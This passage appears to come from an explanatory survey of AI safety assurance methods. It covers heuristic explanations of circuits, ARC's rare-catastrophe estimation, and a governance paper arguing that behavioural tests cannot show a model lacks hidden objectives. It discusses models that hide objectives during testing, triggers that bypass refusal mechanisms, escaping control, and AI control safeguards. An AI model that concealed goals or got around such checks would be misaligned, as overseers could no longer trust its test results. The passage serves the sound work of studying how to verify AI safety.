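An OR gate outputs "true" for three of its four input combinations, so each "true" now has a surprise of only log2(4/3), or 0.415 bits. Noticing that the last gate is OR adds 1 bit, because it could have been AND.

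The circuit has two halves that feed the last gate. The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern with 15 parts. Describing this pattern adds 15 bits to the explanation, but it raises the expected share of "true" outputs from 75% to 78.1% and saves 15.08 bits, so the total barely changes. The last step, which adds 7 bits, is to notice that wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. Because "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", one half always gives the opposite of the other, so the circuit computes "X or not X", which is always true.

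Only the last explanation is a proof. Someone who noticed only the OR gate would estimate that the circuit outputs "true" 75% of the time, when the real figure is 100%. The remaining 106 bits are a sign that the explanation has missed something.

Heuristic explanations could be most useful for failures too rare to find by testing. Neyman and colleagues consider a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Random testing would need about 10^18 samples to estimate the combined probability. An auditor who knows the three conditions can estimate each from about 3 million samples and multiply the results. If a hidden cause instead makes the conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, and the estimate is too low by a factor of 10^12. An attacker could deliberately link the conditions in this way.

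As of 2026, ARC plans to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The estimator must be robust to adversarial cases, because training might otherwise lower the estimate without lowering the risk. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's earlier experiments, reports that methods using a model's internals beat simple sampling at estimating the chance of rare outputs. ARC then turned to simpler networks with random weights. In 2026 it developed fairly general methods that match sampling on problems involving random products, and launched a public contest to improve its estimates for random multi-layer perceptrons. No one yet knows whether these methods will work on large trained models.

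### Claims about behaviour and claims about mechanisms

Most of these methods lead to conclusions about behaviour, even when they use a network's weights.

| Method | What it can show | What it shows about the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Failures are rare on inputs like those tested | Nothing |
| Output verification | No hazardous output occurs in a region | Nothing, although the verifier uses the weights |
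| Simas's audit | Which inputs the decisions depend on | Nothing about internal units |
| Compact proof | Performance is at least a certain level | The structure in the proof is enough to guarantee that level |
| Heuristic explanation | An estimated rate of some behaviour | Which structure accounts for the behaviour, subject to revision |
| Verified circuit search | A circuit matches the network in a region | One circuit that works, though others may exist |

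A proof about a network's behaviour can be enough to support a safety claim. If a verifier proves that no possible input produces a hazardous output, any hazardous mechanism in that version of the network is harmless, and the auditor does not need to find it. But further training could activate the mechanism.

Agarwal's original paper goes further and argues that two networks with identical outputs on every possible input can differ in how well aligned they are, because they may behave differently in new conditions. This does not follow, because new conditions reach a network as new inputs, and the two networks give the same outputs on those too. The cited evidence concerns models that give the same outputs only on their training data. The revised paper no longer uses this argument for its main result.

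### What governance asks of developers

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that recent laws and guidelines assume stronger evidence than testing can provide. They reviewed 21 governance documents, including the EU's AI Act, California's SB-53 and South Korea's AI Basic Act. In their reading, these documents increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, shows no early signs of escaping control and has limited catastrophic capabilities. But the documents mostly accept risk management records, tests and incident reports.

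They mainly argue that a model that hides an objective during testing produces the same test results as a model without one. Better tests help only if they make the hidden behaviour appear. They consider behavioural tests sufficient for claims about bias, robustness or the presence of a capability, but not for claims that a model has no hidden objectives or is not deceptive.

The legal demands may be weaker than this suggests. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a developer can often comply through documentation or internal review, even if no outsider could check the underlying claim. California's SB-53 relies on disclosure and incident reporting, whereas its vetoed predecessor, SB-1047, would have required third parties to assess safety. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 documents against the original text and relied on secondary sources for the rest.

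They propose a voluntary pilot in which a developer makes a precise claim, such as that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. The developer would support it with three kinds of internal evidence, which an independent verifier would reproduce on secure hardware:

- a simple classifier, called a linear probe, that detects from the model's activations whether a prompt calls for a refusal
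- a patching experiment that identifies components whose removal makes refusals much less common
- a comparison showing that these features appeared during safety training.

Probes and smaller patching experiments are considered feasible today for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Full patching on models with more than 405 billion parameters is not yet practical on secure hardware.

The pilot would not establish that a model has no hidden objective, because it accepts only claims that the verifier can test on a set of examples. A probe can detect information that the model does not use, and patching can find one refusal mechanism without showing whether a trigger bypasses it. Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection is that internal evidence could look more convincing than tests while being just as fragile. They reply that agreement between three methods is harder to fake than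 success on one.

Seth and Sankarapu also reject the criticism that better tests would be enough, as they are in aviation. They argue that aircraft fail in well-understood ways and operate within physical limits, while advanced AI systems do not yet have comparable limits. Another alternative is AI control, which means designing safeguards to limit the damage even if the model is misaligned. This avoids having to prove that a hazardous mechanism is absent, but the assurance depends on the safeguards working. Seth and Sankarapu see control and internal evidence as complementary. If the pilot fails to make internal evidence reproducible, they want regulators to narrow the claims that developers must support.
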